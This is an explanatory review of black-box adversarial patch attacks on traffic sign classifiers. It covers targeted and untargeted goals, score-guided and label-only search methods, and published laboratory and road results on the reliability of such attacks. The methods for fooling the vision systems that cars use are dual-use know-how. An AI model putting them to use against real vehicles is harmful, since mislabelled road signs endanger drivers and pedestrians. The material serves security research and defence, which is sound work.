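# Black-box adversarial patch attacks on traffic sign classifiers: targeted and untargeted goals, and what they mean for road safety

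## What is a traffic sign classifier, and what is an adversarial patch attack?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a car function that finds and reads road signs using a forward-facing camera. It shows the current speed limit on the dashboard, alerts the driver to stop signs, and in some cars feeds the system that controls the speed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence that at least thirteen offer TSR.

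A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled example pictures, reads the sign. Such networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial patches, which are visible patterns designed to mislead them. A patch on or near an object can change the label the network gives it, while people still recognise the object easily. Researchers made the first patches with full knowledge of the network they were attacking. They have since also found patches through black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows nothing of the network's internals and at most sends in images and notes the outputs. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so black-box attacks are the relevant kind for road safety.

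### From camera frame to label

A traffic sign may fill only a few dozen pixels in a wide frame from a moving car's camera. Software usually reads the sign in two steps. First, a detector, a model that searches the whole frame, marks a rectangle around each likely sign. The software then cuts out the rectangle, scales it to a fixed size and passes this crop to a classifier, a model that assigns it one label from a fixed list. The chipmaker NVIDIA documents this arrangement in its automotive software, where a network named DriveNet finds the signs and another, SignNet, labels the crops. In the company's speed-limit assistant, according to NVIDIA's *Performing Live*, a network named WaitNet finds the signs and SignNet classifies them.

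Other designs combine the two jobs. A one-stage detector such as YOLO finds and labels signs in a single pass, which makes it fast. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first picks out candidate regions and then labels them, which is slower but more accurate. Wang and colleagues could not say which design the cars they tested use, because the manufacturers do not disclose it. Research on sign classifiers therefore concerns one component of a system whose exact design outsiders do not know.

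To the classifier, a crop is a grid of numbers. A colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels, for example, holds 6,912 of them, three for each pixel. Layer by layer, the network turns these into one raw value zᵢ for each label i on its list. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw values into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people often treat them as the model's confidence in each label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, even if another label scores almost as high.

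Because the scores add up to 1, raising one label's score lowers the scores of others. The classifier always picks a label from its list, whatever the crop contains, so it cannot report that there is no sign unless its makers included that option. Without that option, a patch can make the classifier mislabel a stop sign, but it cannot make the sign disappear. To make a real sign go undetected (a hiding attack) or make the system detect a sign where there is none (an appearing attack), an attacker has to target the detector. Most published tests on production cars have been of these two kinds.

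### The pictures behind the research

Most of this work uses two public collections of sign pictures. One is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They recorded about ten hours of video while driving on German roads by day, and labelled 144,769 pictures of 2,416 physical signs. They then dropped the rare sign types and the short sequences, and kept 30 pictures of each remaining sign, taken as the car drew closer. That left 51,840 pictures in 43 classes. Each picture shows one sign with a narrow border, and the pictures range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data. Because the signs have already been located and cropped, GTSRB tests only the classifier, not the detector.

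By the time the paper came out, the best competition entry, a committee of neural networks, labelled 99.46% of the test pictures correctly. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%, and the best of them, who labelled the whole test set, reached 99.22%. Most of the competing systems mainly confused signs within the same family, such as one speed limit with another or one triangular danger sign with another. A few of the winning committee's errors came from signs partly covered by reflections or graffiti, which people read easily. Attackers have mostly tried to make classifiers mistake a sign for one from a different family, such as a stop sign for a speed limit.

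The other collection, UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, covers 47 types of American sign, with 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. It supplies whole frames with each sign's position marked, so researchers must crop out the signs themselves to train a classifier. Some types are so rare in the dataset that studies often use only the common ones.

Both collections are small by present standards. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merged the main public datasets with pictures from the internet into a set of more than a million images in 454 categories. NVIDIA says SignNet covers 300 American and 200 European sign types. Zhao and colleagues also warn that high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to real driving, since most datasets come from one region and models trained on them often do markedly worse elsewhere. Attack success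 rates against a GTSRB classifier call for the same caution, because the model has only 43 labels, was often trained by the researchers themselves, and reads crops of German signs in daylight.

### Any wrong label, or one chosen label

A patch attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

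Here x is the picture of the clean sign, y is its true label, x′ is the picture with the patch, and F is the classifier, so F(x) is the label with the highest score. The untargeted attack succeeds if F(x′) ≠ y. The targeted attack succeeds if F(x′) = y\*, where y\* is the chosen label and y\* ≠ y. Researchers usually also require F(x) = y, meaning that the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly, so that they don't attribute an existing error to the patch.

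Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the other way round. GTSRB has 43 labels, so an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 42 wrong ones, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. A thorough study of targeted attacks has to test all 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs of a true label and a chosen wrong one.

Suppose a classifier has only three labels. An attacker chooses "speed limit" as the target label and tries two different alterations to a stop sign.

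| Picture | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Label given | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Stop | – | – |
| Alteration A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Yield | Succeeds | Fails |
| Alteration B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Speed limit | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The score for "stop" falls by a similar amount under both alterations, 0.20 under A and 0.25 under B. Under A, most of the lost score goes to "yield", which was already the runner-up and now leads by 0.05. "Speed limit" also gains a little, but not enough for an attacker who needs it to win. Under B, all of the score lost by "stop" goes to "speed limit", which also gains 0.10 from "yield". Getting a chosen label into first place is generally harder than just displacing the true one, and experiments have since measured how much harder.

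### The first printed patches

Most early attacks on image classifiers changed a digital picture everywhere by amounts too small to notice. That does not work on a street, because a camera may not register such faint changes and nobody can repaint the background behind a sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible printed sticker instead. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, the same network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

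The method Brown and colleagues used has shaped much of the later work. They inserted the patch into many different pictures, at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it step by step to raise the average score for "toaster". Because the patch had to work across many scenes, it could not depend on any one of them, which is why the printed version still worked on a real table. They attribute the effect to the classification task, in which a photograph may contain several objects but only one label counts as correct. A network therefore learns to go by the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real one. For comparison, they also inserted a plain picture of a toaster, which did much worse than the patch.

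Each adjustment used the gradient, which measures how the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Computing the gradient requires the network's internal weights. Brown and colleagues had these weights, which is called white-box access. They also tried their patch on a phone app whose network they did not know, where it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

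Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar attack to road signs. Brown and colleagues cite an early version of the study, so the two projects overlapped. The method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), confines the pattern to the surface of the sign and makes it look like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers are used to seeing on signs and ignore. It also optimises over an average, taken across simulated variations and photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels. The team trained two classifiers as targets. LISA-CNN covered the 17 most common LISA signs and classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% on the German set, in which the team had replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German sign to experiment on.

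For the laboratory test, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. When the sign had black and white stickers in the abstract-art style on it, LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45", the label chosen in advance, in 100% of the pictures. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet, and classified every tenth frame of the video. LISA-CNN labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames, but labelled the clean sign "stop" in every frame tested. Against GTSRB-CNN, with "Speed Limit 80" as the target, the attack succeeded in 80% of the laboratory pictures and 87.5% of the road frames.

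Some of the successes behind the 100% laboratory score were narrow. From 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, "Speed Limit 45" scored 0.39 and "stop" 0.30. A second set of stickers, in the style of graffiti, produced the chosen label in 10 of the 15 views. In four of the others the classifier still gave "stop", and in one it gave "yield". The "yield" result is a failure for a targeted attacker but a success for an untargeted one. The targeted and untargeted success rates differed more for a right-turn warning sign on which the team altered only the arrow. The classifier gave the chosen label in 11 of 15 views and a wrong label in all 15, so the same patch had a success rate of 73% as a targeted attack and 100% as an untargeted one.

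One weakness of the experiment is that, in the main tests, the researchers cropped the sign from each picture by hand so that it lined up with the pictures they had used to compute the stickers. In a car, a detector does the cropping, and not always as accurately. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the test of the art stickers with partly random crops, the average targeted success rate was 70% against LISA-CNN and 60% against GTSRB-CNN, while the untargeted rates were 90% and 100%. Imprecise cropping therefore seems more likely to stop the classifier from choosing the attacker's label than to make it choose the correct one. The tests also involved only a handful of signs and sticker designs, so the percentages show that the attack is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would work in general.

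RP2 needs the architecture and weights of the classifier, as Brown and colleagues' method did. Eykholt and colleagues defended this by arguing that defences should be built against the strongest attacker, and that an attacker might get a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. They left it as "an open question" whether RP2 would work without access to the model's internals. Someone without a carmaker's files could not simply repeat their attack, so researchers began to study what an attacker could do with only the model's outputs.

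### What an outsider can see

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Black-box attackers have little or no such knowledge but may have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive the model's predictions. Each query submits one image and returns one prediction. Gray-box attackers fall between the two and may know, for instance, the architecture but not the weights.

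How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. An attacker with score access sees the model's confidence in every label, while one with label-only access sees only the top label. Suppose the model gives a third alteration of the toy stop sign scores of 0.45 for "stop", 0.30 for "yield" and 0.25 for "speed limit". An attacker with score access learns that "stop" has dropped from 0.55 to 0.45, so the change is worth building on. An attacker with label-only access still sees only "stop" and learns almost nothing. Much of the work in black-box research has gone into finding ways around this lack of information.

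An attacker can also create a patch without querying the real model at all. The attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model whose internals can be inspected, computes the patch on it with white-box methods, and hopes that the patch also works on the real model. Researchers call this carry-over "transfer". It succeeds often enough to be a threat, since models trained for the same task tend to share some weaknesses, but Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) point out in *GRAPHITE* that targeted attacks in particular often fail to transfer.

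An outsider seems unlikely to have white-box access to a car on sale. Eykholt and colleagues thought that reverse engineering might provide it, but Wang and colleagues, writing seven years later, know of no effective method that would work on commercial sign recognition in general. Score access is hardly more plausible, because carmakers have no reason to show confidence values on the dashboard. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that real applications, such as autonomous cars, rarely expose their scores, but anyone can observe their final decisions. A 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, likewise treats label-only attacks as the kind that applies to intelligent vehicles. Feng and colleagues go further, arguing that a deployed model must output its top label to be useful, however well its maker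 hides the rest.

This argument is sound for an online service that labels pictures on request, but weaker for a car, which sends the label to its own software and shows the driver at most an icon. Wang and colleagues found that the three cars in their test that could read speed limits displayed the new limit only once they were halfway past the sign, not when the camera detected it. An outsider therefore sees one late result per approach, and that result depends on the detector and any method the car uses to combine frames, as well as on the classifier.

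Label-only access to a production car exists in principle, but it is far too slow for an attack that needs thousands of queries. According to Feng and colleagues, label-only attacks before theirs took tens or hundreds of thousands of queries and worked only on digital images. In the car tests of Wang and colleagues, each run began about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph and took about 22 seconds. At that pace, ten thousand queries would take more than sixty hours of driving, not counting the trips back to the start, and every run would need a newly printed pattern.

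The remaining option is to use a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues regard transfer from publicly available models as the most realistic threat to commercial systems, and they used it in their own tests. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes the same approach, computing patterns on open models and then testing them on two commercial systems. Road tests are needed to find out how often such patterns work on cars.

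Query attacks are best suited to cases where someone can send a model many images directly. NIST gives the example of models that cloud providers rent out, which return labels or confidence values to any customer. Brendel and colleagues tried their label-only attack on two such models, built by the company Clarifai to recognise brands and celebrities. A carmaker or supplier can also query its own sign classifier directly, and Feng and colleagues suggest security testing as a use for their method. An attacker on the street could at most run a query search on a stand-in model, and the result would still have to work on the car's own classifier.

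## How is a patch found when the classifier reveals its scores?

An attacker who can see only the classifier's scores cannot compute the gradient, but can tell from the scores whether a change to the patch brought the classifier closer to an error. The top label may stay the same for hundreds of queries while the scores shift, and the attacker uses those shifts to guide the search.

### Putting a number on progress

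The searcher needs a rule for deciding which of two sets of scores is better. Researchers use a loss, a single number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, state one loss for each goal. For untargeted attacks they use the margin between the true label y and its best rival:

L_margin = z_y − max z_r, taken over all labels r ≠ y

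As before, z stands for the network's raw values. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another label has a higher value than the true one. Since the softmax keeps the labels in the same order, a margin computed from the scores has the same sign.

For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues use the cross-entropy on the chosen label y\*:

L_CE = −z_y\* + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

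This equals −log p_y\*, the negative logarithm of the chosen label's score. It is zero when that score is 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0.

The two losses can rank the same pictures differently, as the toy stop sign shows. Alteration C below is the one that lowered the score for "stop" to 0.45 without changing the label. The margins are calculated from the scores, and the attacker's chosen label is "speed limit".

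| Picture | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.61 |
| Alteration C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Alteration A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.39 |
| Alteration B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.60 |

An untargeted search could go from the clean sign to C, which halves the margin, and then to A, where the margin turns negative and the attack succeeds. A targeted search would rank A and C equally, because "speed limit" scores 0.25 in both. The cross-entropy also has no fixed value at which the attack succeeds. A "speed limit" score of 0.40 is enough if no other label scores higher, but not if "stop" still has 0.45, so the searcher must also check which label wins.

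### Random search

Sparse-RS searches for a patch's position and content by trial and error. At each step it randomly changes one of the two, submits the picture to the classifier and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The changes are large at first and become smaller, so the search explores widely before refining the patch. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, describes the same procedure and the same two losses in Square Attack, an earlier method that alters the whole picture.

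It may seem odd that blind guessing works at all. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and measuring the effect of each one separately would take about as many queries. Croce and colleagues prove that an attacker who settles for a good solution instead of the best one can avoid most of this cost. Their proof covers a simplified case, a linear classifier with d on-off features, of which the attacker may flip k. Random search finds k features that all belong to the m most damaging ones in an expected number of queries below

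(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

If a picture has 150,528 features and the search must flip 50 of them, all from the 15,000 most damaging, the bound is just under 3,000 queries. The proof covers scattered features rather than patches, and it applies to neural networks only approximately, for small changes to a picture. It still explains why the search can succeed without testing every feature.

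Croce and colleagues tested the patch version, Patch-RS, on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects in 1,000 classes. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture. Within 10,000 queries, the attack made the network VGG mislabel 87.8% of the pictures and the network ResNet 79.5%. The median number of queries was about 430 for both, so the attack usually needed only a few hundred. The means were higher, at 2,160 for VGG and 2,808 for ResNet, because each failure counted as 10,000. A white-box attack with a patch of the same size succeeded on 98.3% of the pictures for VGG but only 82.2% for ResNet, so on ResNet the lack of access to the weights lowered the success rate only slightly.

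Each of these patches is made for one picture, which is a serious limitation on the road, because a camera approaching a sign takes many pictures of it and a patch tuned to one may fail on the next. Croce and colleagues also searched for universal patches, which have to work on pictures not used in the search. The program computes the loss over a small batch of pictures and replaces the batch from time to time, so that the patch does not become too specialised. This search took many more queries. With a budget of 100,000 queries and a patch covering about 5% of the picture, Patch-RS made VGG give a chosen label in 70.8% of cases. Patches computed on a surrogate ResNet and then transferred to VGG succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases.

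### Learned placement

Random search discards any information that a rejected change might provide. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, tried to use that information through reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which choices work best. Their agent is a small neural network that picks a position for the patch, a texture from a prepared collection, and the part of the texture to cut out. The attack pastes this piece onto the picture and queries the classifier, whose scores determine the reward. In an untargeted attack, the reward rises as the true label's score falls. In a targeted attack, the reward is the logarithm of the chosen label's score, which is the cross-entropy of Croce and colleagues with the sign reversed. Training makes well-rewarded choices more likely. If one patch is not enough, a new agent learns where to add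 another.

The plain version of the attack uses single-colour rectangles, which can hide part of an object but add nothing that resembles another class. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues found that this version did poorly when it had to produce a particular wrong label, so they built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a second network to extract typical surface patterns from training photographs.

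The dictionary also saved queries in the untargeted tests. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, plain coloured rectangles cut the ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 72.8% to zero, but needed about 9,700 queries per picture and covered 5.4% of it on average. Textured patches cut accuracy to 0.3%, used 983 queries and covered 3.1% of the picture. An older method that placed grey rectangles at random used its full 10,000 queries and covered 18%.

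Most of that gain depends on what the attacker has prepared beforehand. To build the dictionary, the attacker needs example pictures of every class and a network to analyse them, so the attack treats its target as a black box but still relies on outside knowledge. A dictionary of animal fur and fabric would help little against a sign classifier. Signs differ mainly in shape, colour and symbol, and it is unclear how much a texture dictionary made from signs would help.

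The method also succeeds less often when it can cover less of the picture. In the main tests, it could place up to eight patches on a picture. When Croce and colleagues limited it to a single patch covering under 1% of the picture, it succeeded on 46.1% of the pictures for VGG and 49.0% for ResNet, well below Patch-RS under the same limits. The same attack can have a success rate of almost 100% or less than half, depending on the rules of the test. Mahmood and Rathbun therefore warn against comparing success rates from different papers, because some researchers count every wrong label as a success, while others count it only if the attack stayed within fixed limits on queries or on changes to the picture.

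### Estimating the gradient

A third approach tries to recover the gradient that white-box attackers get for free. The searcher submits the picture with the current patch P, then nudges all the patch's pixels slightly in a random direction u and submits it again. The difference between the two losses, divided by the size μ of the nudge, is the slope in that direction. Averaging over R random directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

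g ≈ (1/R) Σⱼ [L(P + μuⱼ) − L(P)] / μ · uⱼ

The searcher then changes the patch slightly in the direction estimated to lower the loss, and repeats the process. Testing each direction takes a query, and an estimate from only a few directions is noisy because even a fairly small patch has thousands of pixel values that could each affect the scores.

Croce and colleagues measured how much this noise weakens an attack by replacing the real gradients in a white-box attack with estimated ones. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 55.1% of the pictures for VGG, down from 98.3% with real gradients, and on 40.6% for ResNet, down from 82.2%. Position is also hard to optimize with gradients because a patch moves in whole pixels, so there is no smooth slope to follow from one place to the next, whereas a random search can simply try a new place.

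In *BB-PATCH*, Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) used estimated gradients to make patches that each work on many pictures. Like Brown and colleagues with their toaster sticker, they averaged the loss over different pictures and random placements of the patch, but they had access only to the network's outputs. On ImageNet, their patch lowered the accuracy of three networks from 64–68% to 34–36%. PatchAttack has a much larger effect, but it makes new patches for every picture. A patch made on one of the three networks worked about equally well on the other two.

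Kumar and colleagues also tested their attack on dashboard-camera pictures of 44 drivers, which a classifier had to label as safe or distracted driving. Their patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.6% to 51.2% and VGG16's from 98.1% to 75.3%. On four of the five networks, it reduced accuracy more than a white-box patch made with Brown and colleagues' method. An attacker with the weights should be able to do at least as well as one without them, so the white-box patch was probably not tuned as well as it could have been. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many queries their patches took, so their method cannot be ranked against the others on efficiency.

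Researchers still use learned placement and estimated gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses both to stop detectors from reporting an object, again with access only to their scores.

### From irregular patches to plain rectangles

Patch-RS moves a single square around. Newer methods leave the shape and number of patches open, which gives the attacker more options but makes the search much larger. *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches for several irregular patches at once. It first maintains a population of candidate solutions, mixes them to produce new ones and keeps those that do better, so that shape, position and content develop together. It then keeps the shapes fixed and refines the content. A further step merges scattered fragments into connected patches, which could in principle be printed.

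*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses filled rectangles, each in one colour and turned at any angle, which look like scratches or bits of tape. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) had already used an evolutionary search to find scratch-like marks. Two straight scratches fooled an ImageNet classifier only 60% of the time, and curved ones did better.

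STROKE adds one rectangle at a time, trying a few random candidates and keeping the best. Once the rectangles cover a set share of the picture, it starts replacing them instead. It removes one rectangle, tries random substitutes and accepts any that improves the result. This second stage is important when the rectangles can cover only a small area. In a separate test at the 1% setting, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 64.0% with adding alone and 84.6% with both stages.

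For untargeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues minimise the true label's score rather than using the margin. This is a cruder guide because it ignores which labels gain the lost score. On the toy sign, scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would count as better than 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, although only the second set produces an error. This seems to have done little harm in practice. The table gives their untargeted results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The PatchAttack results are for its textured version, and the averages count each failure as 10,000 queries.

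| Attack | Success at 1% of the picture | Average queries | Success at 2% of the picture | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | 51.0% | 5,705 | 57.0% | 5,091 |
| Patch-RS | 88.2% | 1,990 | 93.6% | 1,408 |
| IMPACT | 90.0% | 1,518 | 96.4% | 1,044 |
| STROKE | 92.8% | 1,469 | 98.4% | 796 |

STROKE did better still on VGG16, where it succeeded on every picture with an average of 231 queries at 1% and 176 at 2%. On ViT-B/16, a newer transformer network, it succeeded on about 95% of the pictures at both settings. Forcing a chosen label was much harder for all four attacks.

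STROKE's lead over IMPACT is less certain than it looks in the table, because Gupta and colleagues took the figures for the other three attacks from the IMPACT paper. When they reran two of them on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting, IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% of the pictures with an average of 839 queries, compared with 98.4% and 796 for STROKE. The query counts are close, but STROKE was clearly faster, taking 0.22 seconds per picture compared with 22.5 for IMPACT and 0.77 for Patch-RS.

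The areas are not strictly comparable either. STROKE switches from adding to replacing when the average coverage over a batch of pictures reaches the threshold, so some pictures may end up with more than 1% or 2% covered. Part of its lead could come from this extra coverage.

Even so, such simple marks work surprisingly well. Gupta and colleagues also tried circles and ellipses of about the same area, and these succeeded on 95% to 98% of the pictures, so the exact shape does not seem to matter much. An attacker who can see the scores apparently needs neither a texture dictionary nor an elaborate pattern to cause some error, as long as the marks can go wherever they do the most damage.

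### From photographs to road signs

Nearly all of these results come from ImageNet photographs, and nearly all are digital, meaning the program writes the patch directly into the image file. The classifier therefore receives every pixel exactly as the search chose it, without the changes that a printer, camera, weather or different angle could introduce.

In a small test, Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered pictures with a phone from 20 centimetres away, without any tilt, and had ResNet-50 classify the photographs. STROKE's success rate dropped from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT's dropped from 85% to 52%, which made it slightly more successful than STROKE on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but a fixed distance of 20 centimetres is about as easy as a physical test can be. A patch on a sign has to work from tens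 of metres away while the car is moving.

The low resolution of sign crops is another obstacle. A patch covering one per cent of a 224-by-224 photograph has about 500 pixels, but one covering the same share of a 48-by-48 sign crop has only 23. That leaves little room for a detailed pattern, and the camera may blur it. A patch on a sign also has to stay on the sign, while a patch on a photograph can lie anywhere, including the background. But a sign fills most of its crop, so a patch on it is always close to the features the classifier relies on.

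The number of labels also affects how easily an attack succeeds. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, so a photograph usually has another label that fits almost as well, and a small change may be enough to cause an error. A sign classifier with 43 labels, or with the 16 or 17 common American ones, has fewer close alternatives, although speed limit signs still look much alike. ImageNet results are therefore useful for comparing these searches, but they are a poor guide to success rates on signs.

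*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) describes one of the few score-guided searches on signs. Etim and Szefer wanted a plain black or white sticker that would cause an error at the same place on any sign. Their search, which is simpler than any of those above, tries every position in the area that all the signs share, records the classifier's scores for wrong labels, and selects the position where these are highest on average. They tested it on LISA-CNN, the type of network that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with full access to its weights.

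The search almost always found a position that worked for all the signs, with one sticker or with two. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label ranged from about 23% to over 95%. But the test covered only three signs, a stop, a yield and a merge sign, each in a single Street View picture, and the stickers existed only in the image files. Some stickers were large enough to hide much of the sign. With a single black sticker, the wrong label's score tended to rise with the sticker's size, which suggests that much of the effect came from simply covering the sign.

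Whichever sign Etim and Szefer started from, the most common wrong answer was "pedestrian crossing". They treated the network as a black box and could not explain why. An attacker who wanted that label could have got it easily, but one who wanted a speed limit could not have relied on the same search.

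## How is a patch found when only the predicted label is visible?

Without the classifier's scores, an attacker can rarely tell whether a change to the patch has moved the classifier closer to an error. The published workarounds all have drawbacks, usually more queries, a larger altered area, or both.

### Why most answers carry no information

In a targeted attack, let s(P) be 1 if the classifier gives the chosen label with patch P and 0 if it gives any other. If an attacker estimates gradients using s in place of the loss, almost every small random change to the patch leaves s unchanged, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Random search also rarely makes progress, because it would accept only the rare change that produces the chosen label outright.

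If one small change in a thousand alters the label, each answer from the classifier provides about 0.01 bits of information on average, compared with one bit from a fair coin toss.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, tested several score-guided attacks without the classifier's real scores. They gave the attacks only the top label, converted into crude scores, with a high score for that label and the same lower score for every other. Patch-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, made a ResNet mislabel 55.4% of ImageNet photographs with a patch covering 10% of the picture. With real scores, Croce and colleagues had reached 79.5% on a ResNet with a patch less than a tenth of that size. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS produced the chosen label for only 0.1% of the photographs, even when allowed 50,000 queries and a patch covering 24%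 of the picture.

PatchAttack, which uses a dictionary of textures, still forced the chosen label in 82.0% of cases. Its textures already resemble the target class, so some of its first guesses succeed, and success is the only useful feedback an attacker gets from the label alone.

### Starting from a picture that already succeeds

Most label-only methods work backwards. Brendel and colleagues' attack starts with a picture that already has a wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The picture ends up close to the decision boundary, the line in the space of all pictures where the label changes.

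Queries are far more informative there. Close to the boundary, about half of all small nudges fall on either side, so each answer is worth nearly a full bit. Later attacks use these answers to estimate the direction that leads away from the true label:

g ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(x′ + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

Here x′ is the picture on the boundary, the uᵢ are n random directions, δ is the size of the nudge, and φ is +1 if the nudged picture gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the true one. The formula resembles the estimate that uses scores, except that each direction counts only as good or bad. Brendel and colleagues' original attack took more than 100,000 queries on ImageNet, according to Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, and its successors have cut that number by a factor of between ten and a thousand. More recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks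 with small query budgets in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which covers general photographs and commercial image services but not road signs.

Chen and colleagues applied the backward approach to patches. Their method, DevoPatch, cuts a rectangle out of an ordinary photograph of the target class and pastes it onto the original picture at the same position. The search never changes the colours inside the rectangle. It looks only for two opposite corners, so it has to find four whole numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. The starting rectangles are so large that the classifier already gives the chosen label. The program keeps a small population of them, combines and shifts their corners, and replaces the largest whenever it finds a smaller one that still produces that label. The search thus minimises area instead of a loss, and area, unlike the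 label, can change a little at a time.

On ResNet, DevoPatch needed about 1,350 queries on average for an untargeted attack and 1,260 for a targeted one. It succeeded on every picture, but a rectangular patch that can grow to cover almost the whole picture will nearly always succeed, because the result is then a photograph of the target class. Patch area is therefore a better measure than success rate. It averaged 10.0% of the picture for untargeted attacks and 23.8% for targeted ones. The vision transformer ViT-B required slightly larger patches, averaging 13.8% and 26.0%. When Chen and colleagues used plain colours instead of photographs, untargeted attacks still worked with 14% to 15% of the picture covered, but targeted attacks rarely did.

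They call this the first study of label-only patch attacks. Three years earlier, Feng and colleagues had used their GRAPHITE method to alter limited parts of a road sign with access only to the predicted label, though the altered areas were irregular shapes rather than a single rectangle.

Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch on photographs and faces, not on signs. On faces, where the network decides whether two pictures show the same person, impersonation took patches covering only 5% to 12% of the picture. Signs, like faces, share a common layout, so attacks on them might also need less than a quarter of the picture. But on signs, the attack would paste a piece of a speed limit sign over a stop sign, which a driver would probably notice.

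### GRAPHITE: counting successes over many views

A picture on the decision boundary may fail once printed, because even a slight change in angle or light can restore the true label. Feng and colleagues tested a boundary method on 90 pairs of a true and a chosen label, drawn from ten German signs. The method forced the chosen label for every pair, but the altered signs kept that label in only 1.5% of simulated views with different angles, distances and lighting. The search used about 920,000 queries per pair.

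GRAPHITE treats this weakness as the solution to the information problem. For each candidate pattern, the program creates many simulated views of the altered sign, submits them all and counts how many receive the chosen label. The share is the pattern's transform-robustness:

TR(M, δ) = share of simulated views t for which F(t(x + M·δ)) = y\*

M, the mask, marks the pixels that the attack may change, and δ is the change made to them. Each single answer is still yes or no, but the share of yes answers across the views can take many values. Some views lie just short of the boundary, so a small improvement to the pattern pushes a few of them across, and the count might rise from 62 in 100 to 64. The attacker can therefore use the share much like a score. Feng and colleagues measured the share and found that it never jumped sharply after a small change to the pattern, provided that they used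 enough views.

The same number also measures what an attacker on a road would want, a pattern that works from many positions. The full goal is to make the mask small and the robustness high at once, which Feng and colleagues write as minimising

λ · |M| − TR(M, δ)

where |M| is the number of altered pixels and λ is the weight given to keeping it low. They prove that finding the best small mask is NP-complete, which means that no fast method is known that always finds it. GRAPHITE therefore looks for a good mask rather than the best one.

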